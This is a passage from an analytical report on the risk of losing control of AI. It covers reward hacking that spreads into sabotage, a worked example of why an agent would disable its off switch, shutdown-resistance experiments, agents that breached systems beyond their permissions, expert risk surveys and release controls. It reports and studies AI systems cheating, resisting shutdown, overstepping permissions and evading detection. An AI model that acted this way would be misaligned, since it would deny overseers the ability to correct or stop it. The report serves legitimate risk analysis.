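The sceptic is right about hostility, but the premise doesn't depend on it. An agent could break into a server just to get a better test score. "Sloppy" also suggests that a careful developer could avoid the problem, which is doubtful for the tasks that developers most want to automate. People want AI to do research and large engineering projects partly because this work is slow and expensive for humans, but checking it properly is slow and expensive too. Even a very careful developer will probably leave some gap between what the score rewards and what they intended.

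A model that learns to cheat during training may also learn more serious kinds of misbehavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real coding exercises where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging the code of a safety research project. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared.

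#### Can training fix it?

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), an Anthropic study that tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which they could misbehave. Training a model on similar dilemmas improved its test score but not its results in separate audits of its behavior, so it had apparently learned something about the test. Training a model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas reduced the model's misbehavior on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should act and why.

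If teaching a model reasons carries over to new situations better than drilling it on examples, developers can make the second premise less true. Seven months later, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

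These two findings are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that broad generalization is possible, while Lindsey described what usually happens. The usual case matters a great deal for loss of control, because developers can't easily rehearse the situations in which an agent could do the most harm, and they can't train a model on real opportunities to escape.

### How a harmless goal can make shutdown an obstacle

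Cheating on tests is very different from resisting human control, but an older theoretical argument links the two. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from being changed, unless designers took care to prevent it. Bostrom (2012) developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* and called it *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate steps are useful for almost any final goal, so a capable system is likely to take them whatever its goal. Bostrom paired this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. Together they imply that greater intelligence wouldn't by itself make a system's goals humane, and that even mundane goals could lead to conflict with people.

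Suppose a library sets an agent to catalogue 10,000 old index cards by Friday, and the agent chooses whatever plan it expects to get the most cards done. There is a 30% chance that staff will switch it off on Wednesday to install an update, when it will have done 4,000. If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect to finish

0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 4,000 = 8,200 cards.

Suppose the agent could also disable the switch, which would take as long as 100 cards. It would then finish 9,900 cards, 1,700 more than it would average if it left the switch alone. Disabling the switch is therefore the better plan, even though the agent's goal doesn't mention survival and the agent needn't fear anything. More generally, interfering is the better plan whenever *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a shutdown, *L* is the work that a shutdown would prevent, and *c* is the work the agent gives up to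 interfere. In the library, *p* × *L* is 1,800 cards and *c* is 100.

The formula also suggests how to prevent the problem. The library could make interference less worthwhile by locking the switch away or penalizing any attempt to touch it. It could give the agent a goal that includes stopping when told to. Or it could build an agent that is unsure what the staff want and treats their wish to switch it off as evidence that it should stop, as *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed. Each is harder than it sounds. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) found, for example, that simple ways of rewarding an agent for accepting shutdown can give it a reason to cause the shutdown.

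The example also assumes an agent that calculates how to maximize a goal. Today's models acquire many habits in training, and nobody writes a single goal into them, so the theory might not apply to them at all. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), the nonprofit Palisade Research tested this by giving models simple math problems and telling them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, then reran a version of the experiment in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* When they made it clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models stopped resisting.

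Both results fit the library example. The models interfered when the task seemed to matter more than the shutdown, and stopped interfering when the instructions made clear which took priority. It's reassuring that the interference doesn't seem to require a survival instinct. But preventing it seems to depend on clear instructions, and people will often fail to say which of two things matters more.

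#### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects this argument. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Zador and LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They say humans evolved that drive as social animals competing for survival, and machines have no such history. Designers choose what a machine is for, and LeCun thinks they would have to be remarkably foolish to build a very powerful one with an open-ended goal and no safeguards.

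In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he also proposed a design for a system that would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions. A module would assign a penalty to each predicted result, and the system would carry out the plan with the lowest penalty. Designers would fix some of the penalties permanently, so that learning couldn't change them. If harming people or resisting an operator always carried a prohibitive penalty, the system would reject any plan that involved either. Obedience would be built into the system, whereas today's language models learn it in training, and clever prompting can sometimes undo it.

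Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a drive to dominate, as the library example shows, so the evolutionary argument doesn't address it. The design is a better answer, but its fixed rule against resisting the operator works only as well as the system can recognize resistance. The system would have to learn that from examples, much as present models learn what counts as a good answer. A planner searching for the plan that scores best on its objective would tend to find cases where the learned concept differs from actual resistance, which is another form of reward hacking.

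Companies are selling agents based on language models, which LeCun himself doubts can be controlled, rather than systems of the design he proposes. He may still be right that somebody could build an obedient system his way. His argument is therefore a strong objection to the claim that loss of control is inevitable, but it does little to rebut the claim that the present course is risky.

### Premise 3: defeating correction

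An AI system with a bad goal is a manageable problem if people can correct it. To prevent this, the system would have to avoid detection, get out of reach of the people who detect it, or withstand their attempts to stop it.

There is evidence for the first two. The Zero Energy result shows that models can work their way through a defended network when nobody is watching it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems acted outside the limits OpenAI had set for them. In a separate incident at AISI, agents under test took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

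Remaining free after an escape is much harder. The developer controls the electricity and the chips, and can call the police. An escaped agent would have to keep itself running and hidden for months while skilled people looked for it. METR and Epoch AI found models weakest at this type of task, which is open-ended and has few clear signs of success. Defenders can also use AI. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to harden Firefox throughout 2026, and its engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round left fewer and subtler bugs, according to Help Net Security.

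This is the best objection to the argument as a whole, at least for now, but two things weaken it. Grinstead also said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities, so a browser that several models had already examined still had many vulnerabilities for a stronger one to find. Most software gets far less attention than Firefox. The objection also relies on a weakness in the models' judgment that may not last. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could handle doubled every eight months, and three months later it revised this to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security reports in *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Judgment may improve more slowly because it is harder to score and therefore to train, but nobody knows how much more slowly.

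An agent can do great damage without resisting human control for long. Going unnoticed for a weekend may be enough if it uses that time to do something people can't undo. The third premise combines an observation about temporary evasion with a prediction about lasting resistance.

### Premise 4: getting the access

Developers connected their AI agents to the internet because agents are more useful that way, whereas Bostrom and others once imagined that a dangerous AI might have to persuade people to let it out of an isolated computer.

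OpenAI's researchers are an extreme example. According to OpenAI, the median researcher in October 2026 used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). Nobody can closely follow 16 agents at once. Some of the work is also sensitive because it is close to the process that produces the agents' successors. OpenAI's agents launch training runs, succeeding 35% of the time, and monitor them, succeeding 79% of the time.

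#### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case against this premise. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control, comparable to electricity or the internet. Their argument depends on the difference between capability and power. A model may be able to do a task in a laboratory years before anyone lets it do the same task where the outcome matters. Hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new technology slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences and regulators oversee their work.

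In their view, this slowness acts as a safety test, because an AI has to do well at less important work before it gets authority over anything important. A system that took its instructions disastrously literally, or grabbed resources to meet a trivial goal, would fail long before anybody put it in charge of a factory. They think companies have commercial reasons to insist on this, since an agent that ignores its owner is a bad product.

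Narayanan and Kapoor also object to treating control as a choice between perfectly aligned AI and a human who approves every action. Engineers use many other methods, such as auditing, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on permissions, to manage machines that are faster and stronger than people. They suggest that much human work may in future consist of controlling AI. They worry more about accidents, misuse and the concentration of power than about a system that escapes, and they prefer policies that make society resilient over policies that keep powerful models in few hands.

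Their account probably describes power companies and hospitals well, but it describes AI developers badly. Developers have given agents the most freedom in the shortest time, and they adopted agents for research within months. No regulator makes an AI company show that an agent is reliable before it starts a training run. The Hugging Face breach didn't follow a long probation either, since it happened while the agents were taking a test.

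The probation also assumes that good behavior on unimportant tasks predicts good behavior on important ones, and Lindsey's remark gives reason to doubt this. A new employee with a perfect record in the mailroom might still steal from the vault, and employers know far more about people than anyone knows about models.

Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor identify a way people could weaken the fourth premise, since people decide a model's permissions, unlike its aims. If developers treated their own agents with a power company's caution, the premise would be much weaker. At present they generally don't, so the premise already describes AI companies, but it is still a prediction about most critical infrastructure.

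### Premise 5: competition and time

Safeguards also improve, so the argument requires a reason to think they will arrive too late. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (United Nations, 2026).

The gap may be widening because AI now speeds up AI development. METR, which was given unusual access to Anthropic, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes from this that fully self-improving AI might be less than a year away. That is a large step from an estimate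 with such a wide range, and outsiders can't easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Competition discourages any one company from slowing down, because a company that waited six months for better safeguards would risk falling behind those that didn't. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 soon after Google's Gemini 4 models took the lead on several benchmarks, and shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Even if the leading companies all agreed to wait, open-weight models would reach similar capabilities. AISI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

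Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition generally works against safety. They point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records lost ground to Waymo. AI companies have also held back at times. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, and OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The time OpenAI's staff recorded on safety and alignment work rose 77% between January and September 2026. If AI speeds up research in general, it should also speed up research on safeguards.

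But when a self-driving car crashes, it does so in public, and its maker bears the consequences. A company whose agents misbehave internally may be able to keep the matter quiet, and if the harm falls on everyone, the company suffers only a small part of it. Developers do respond to failures. OpenAI's safety work, for example, began growing significantly faster after the July breach. Responding to failures is a good way to improve safety as long as the failures are small enough to recover from.

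### What the conclusion depends on

The conclusion requires the second, third and fourth premises. If no system had unintended aims, there would be nothing to correct. If people could always correct a system with unintended aims, it would remain an ordinary malfunction, and without access it could not do harm. The first premise matters because it makes the third and fourth easier to satisfy, since an agent that waits for approval at every step gives people many chances to stop it. The argument could hold without the fifth, because a single careful developer with no rivals might still make a disastrous mistake, although it would have more time to learn how to avoid one.

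Observed events now support every essential premise of the argument for a brief and limited loss of control. A severe loss would require two of those premises to hold in a stronger form than anyone has seen. Models have cheated and exceeded their permissions to complete assigned tasks, but nobody has shown that a deployed model keeps a harmful aim of its own over months and across different tasks. Nor has any model withstood a determined effort to shut it down. People who accept this evidence can still disagree about the danger. It will seem high to those who expect rising capability to bring both developments soon, but it can seem low to those who think that better training will prevent lasting harmful aims, or that human defenders will always be able to shut a model down.

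## How large the risk is thought to be

The most useful recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which in May and June 2026 asked its members how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert gave 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Other groups' medians for global disasters range from about 0.1% to 25%, and one researcher has gone as high as 99.99%. The estimates differ partly because the forecasters were answering different questions.

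### The LEAP forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) roughly monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project's purpose as mapping what experts and the public believe about AI and why. The panel has over 300 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organizations. It also has 60 superforecasters, who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists give written reasons for their forecasts. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, while most expert surveys question a different group each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that this may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

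The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth survey, which defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, or over 800 million people today. In the survey's slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In its rapid scenario, AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 in the slow scenario, and at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050 in the rapid one. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before one this large could happen.

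Anyone with a view on the speed of progress can combine the two forecasts for 2100. If *r* is the probability of rapid progress, the risk is

(1 − *r*) × 2% + *r* × 10% = 2% + 8% × *r*.

Someone who puts the chance of rapid progress at 25% gets 4%, and someone who puts it at 75% gets 8%. These figures are approximate because they treat every future without rapid progress as a slow one, although LEAP also has a moderate scenario, and because a group's median answers may not combine the way one person's would.

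Expert forecasts from the summer of 2025 suggest that *r* is about a quarter. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario had come closest to the truth, though that isn't quite a probability. The case for a higher figure has grown since then, partly because of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On the other hand, the rapid scenario is demanding because it includes physical work, and experts expect even desk work to take a long time. In LEAP's eighth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform most professionals at nearly all desk work. The median expert's date was 2050, assuming that it happens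 this century.

These forecasts put the risk at only 10% even if progress is rapid. Many AI safety specialists think it is much higher, so different expectations about the speed of progress can't fully explain the disagreement. The survey closed on June 10, 2026, so its answers probably don't reflect the Hugging Face breach, which continued into July.

The same panel considers a much smaller disaster likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Panelists most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

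### What other surveys found

In February 2026, 59 people who lead or shape work on AI safety and other existential risks answered a survey before an invitation-only summit. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or a pandemic would count too. Respondents read "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

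*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others said. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, including systems that pursue unintended goals. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. With pragmatic precautions, 5 risks still reached that level. The study set a much lower bar for a catastrophe than LEAP did, which helps explain why its results sound far more alarming. According to the University of Queensland (2026), more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights would each count as one.

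The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), dates from the fall of 2023. It covered 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Respondents were randomly assigned different questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% among those asked how likely future AI advances were to cause it, and 10% among those asked how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause it.

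The Forecasting Research Institute brought experts and superforecasters together in 2022 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

A smaller project followed in April and May 2023 to examine why the groups disagreed so much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The two groups read, argued and talked by video for eight weeks. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Several concerned participants lowered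 their estimates because AI had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything the skeptics said.

| Source | Who answered | When | Event | Horizon | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts (panel of over 300) | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
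| Pre-summit survey | 59 AI safety and existential risk leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or global collapse of democracy and civil rights | Five years | At least 10% for each of 18 risks (no single median) |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers | Fall 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
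| Grace and colleagues | 655 AI researchers | Fall 2023 | The same | 100 years | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | 661 AI researchers | Fall 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | 11 skeptics and 11 concerned experts | April–May 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% and 20% |
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters and AI experts (169 participants in all fields) | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% and 3% |

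### Why the numbers differ

Estimates can differ several-fold depending on which event people are asked about. In the 2022 tournament, the same superforecasters who gave 0.38% for extinction gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe that didn't have to kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues counted a collapse as unrecoverable only if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. By that definition, AI could run the world forever without causing an existential catastrophe, as long as enough people survived and prospered. The leaders surveyed in February could count the same future as permanent disempowerment, so their 25% and the concerned group's 20% aren't estimates of quite the same event.

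The wording of a question can change the estimates even when the event it describes hardly changes. Researchers asked about extinction caused by human inability to control AI gave a median of 10%, while those asked about extinction caused by AI advances gave 5%. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any extinction caused by inability to control AI is also caused by an AI advance. No individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version, but the same thing had happened in 2022, so it probably wasn't a sampling accident. Perhaps a specific way for things to go wrong is easier to imagine. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* then described the 5% as the chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, which is much closer to the question that got 10%.

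Members of the public are even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was worded. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other very unlikely events. Experts may also be influenced by numbers they have seen. The 2022 tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%.

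The estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly modified version of the first question from the 2023 survey to an audience at Harvard before the speakers began. The median was around 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Some of this gap may reflect two years of AI progress or differences in how people could respond, but people worried about AI are surely more likely to attend such an event. The February summit has this selection problem by design, and the 2023 survey may have it too, since only 15% of invited researchers took part.

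Selection doesn't make the worried people wrong. Flood engineers probably worry about floods more than most people do, but their views are still worth hearing. Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though skilled in machine learning, have little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. These surveys don't show whether the arguments persuade people who study them or whether people who already find them persuasive go on to study them.

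#### Has anyone earned our trust?

Nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction, so the nearest substitute is to check how well the same forecasters do on questions that are settled sooner. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had been settled. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

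The experts may still be wrong about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate once questions on other subjects were included, and both had been too optimistic about green technology. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The results are therefore a good reason to expect faster AI progress than these forecasters did, but a much weaker reason to trust anyone's estimate of what happens afterwards. When superforecasters in the 2022 tournament assumed that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, their extinction forecast more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%.

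#### What the skeptics and the worried disagree about

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for reasons why eight weeks of argument had changed so little. The participants had worked hard, with the median skeptic spending 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas.

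The two groups disagreed about what would happen next, and how soon. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes and how difficult it would be to kill every human. The concerned group started from what had happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. It also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, such as the argument that many different goals would lead an AI to resist shutdown.

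When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the gap nearly closed, with the skeptics giving 30% and the concerned group 40%. Many of the skeptics thought AI was dangerous but expected people to have centuries to deal with it. One of them said that a skeptic would consider a 1% risk high.

The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer together. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar organization that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even this was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. But the skeptics generally said that real demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would, and there have been several partial demonstrations in 2026. Their 0.12% estimate may therefore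 be a poor guide to what they would say today.

### Individual estimates

Individuals' estimates vary even more than the survey results. People in the field call such an estimate a *p(doom)*, short for probability of doom, but doom can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put his at 99.99%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. LeCun calls any figure a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

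Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, has put the risk at 10% to 20%. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher warned publicly of human extinction, he told the BBC that a 10% risk seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). But he has also said that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". These remarks are compatible, because a guess by someone who understands the technology is some evidence that the risk isn't negligible, even if the difference between 10% and 20% means little.

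Paul Christiano has given more specific warnings about loss of control itself. He helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. That month he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

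In November, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wiblin (2026) published the lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. This doesn't require anyone to die, but he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would.

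Christiano gave no overall figure this time, and said that none could be derived from a model or a comparable set of past events. He said a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He hopes and expects that they won't, so he thinks the real figure is much lower, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government action. Quoting the 50% without saying that it assumes the fastest and easiest approach makes him sound more pessimistic than he is.

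His September figure of 15% is still much higher than the 1% that LEAP's median expert gave for a catastrophe by 2030 with rapid progress. Unlike Christiano's event, LEAP's counts only if hundreds of millions of people die. Christiano had also seen the summer's incidents, which he regards as roughly what one would expect shortly before something very bad. These two differences probably don't explain all of the fifteenfold gap. Christiano seems to find an AI takeover in the near future much more plausible than the typical LEAP expert did.

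### A judgment without a percentage

Anthropic assesses the risk from its own models, and the safeguards on them, in its risk reports. In the report published in August 2026, which covered the period up to July 15, it raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but said the evidence might still support the older rating.

METR published a review of that assessment in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring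 was weaker than it looked from outside. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also reads METR as accepting the conclusion but questioning the method.

"Low" is hard to compare with a percentage, and METR's judgment covers one developer at one time, so it can't show whose forecast for 2100 is right. But METR explained what its conclusion rests on, which makes it more useful in that respect than most of the percentages. If the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm, the conclusion becomes less reliable with each stronger model, and Anthropic has released stronger models since July.

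### How much of this is loss of control?

Most of these estimates don't isolate loss of control. The catastrophe in LEAP's question could begin with terrorists using AI to make a weapon, or with an AI-assisted military system following its commanders' instructions. Among the large surveys, the 2023 question about human inability to control AI comes closest to isolating it. But that question's median was higher than the median for the broader question that should include it, so the two answers can't be used to separate loss of control from other risks.

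Two essays written for prize competitions on AI forecasting separate the risk of loss of control from other AI risks. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* assumes that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 and estimates a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe related to it. About 6 percentage points of that come from loss of control, and the rest from other dangers, such as AI making existing threats worse.

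Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, estimates the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, but warns against relying on a single average. Someone might think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 40%. Their average would be about 4.5%, even though they think the real risk is either much lower or much higher. Finding out which it is may be more useful to them than refining the average.

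Both essays predate the agents of 2026, and each relies on a single set of assumptions about how a catastrophe would unfold. They show that it's possible to separate loss of control from other dangers, but their figures deserve less weight than LEAP's.

None of the estimates separates the risk that arises before a model's release from the risk that arises after it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, assesses one part of the pre-release risk, that of rogue deployments by agents used inside AI companies. Because it covers only internal use, it can't show what share of the total risk is internal. LEAP's 2% and 10% are therefore not enough to estimate how much a release control would reduce the risk, even if both numbers are exactly right.

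## What release controls can reduce, and what lies outside them

Release controls can reduce only the risk that depends on people outside the developer getting a model. How much they reduce the overall risk of losing control of an AI system depends on how that loss might happen, whether the rules cover the model in question, and whether the controls only delay a release or change what customers receive.

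### Five kinds of release control

In a *staged release*, a developer makes a model available in steps and watches what happens between them. OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to write fake news and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest nine months later. In the meantime, OpenAI monitored online forums, where it saw people discussing misuse but little sign that anyone was attempting it. It also hoped researchers would use the time to work on defenses.

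GPT-2 was also an early case of *access for selected users*. Four research organizations became partners to study questions such as how easily machine-written text fools people. Anthropic also gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, but those partners were defending important software. Partners chosen by the developer may worry that they will lose access if they report unflattering findings. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggested that a neutral "staged release board" could choose who gets a model early.

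*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options into six levels, from models that outsiders may not know exist to models whose every component anyone can download. More open releases make outside research easier and control harder. Selecting users works much better for hosted models than for downloadable ones, because a developer can cut off a customer's account but can't stop an approved user from sharing the model file.

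A regulator or developer can also make release *conditional on safeguards* such as identity checks or monitoring. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes stricter conditions for more capable models. People could anonymously use deliberately limited models for education, but would have to register to use stronger ones. Only vetted organizations would get the most capable models, which could still be monitored, slowed down, repaired or withdrawn after release.

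A *fixed waiting period* sets a minimum time before release, whatever the tests find. This is useful if nobody fully trusts the tests, but it delays safe models as much as dangerous ones. There is also no obvious length to choose. Solaiman notes that serious research into a model's effects on society can take anything from weeks to years.

Under *approval or licensing*, a developer needs an authority's permission. The idea became prominent in the United States in 2023, when, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, both supported licensing before the Senate. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues compared a license to deploy a model widely with the approval of a new drug. They thought licenses were justified only for the most dangerous AI activities, and doubted that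 a deployment license would be enough even for those, because someone might steal the model first or the developer might use it internally without ever selling it. They suggested adding a license for development, and pointed out that the US already requires special certification to test experimental aircraft.

### The best case for controlling releases

Most simply, a limited release means that fewer copies of an agent run in fewer places. As an invented example, if one agent session in a million led to a serious unauthorized action, a preview with 10,000 sessions a day would average one such action every 100 days, while a public launch with 10 million sessions a day would average ten a day. With fewer customers, fewer agents have access to bank accounts or servers, and the developer can choose customers who are likely to notice when something goes wrong. But a rare fault may not appear during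 a small preview, which is a reason to expand access in several steps.

A delay also gives defenders time. An agent that had escaped, or was trying to, would probably need to break into other computers, which is harder if people have already repaired them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the period before open-weight models catch up as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. But this time helps only if defenders get their repairs onto people's machines before it runs out. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

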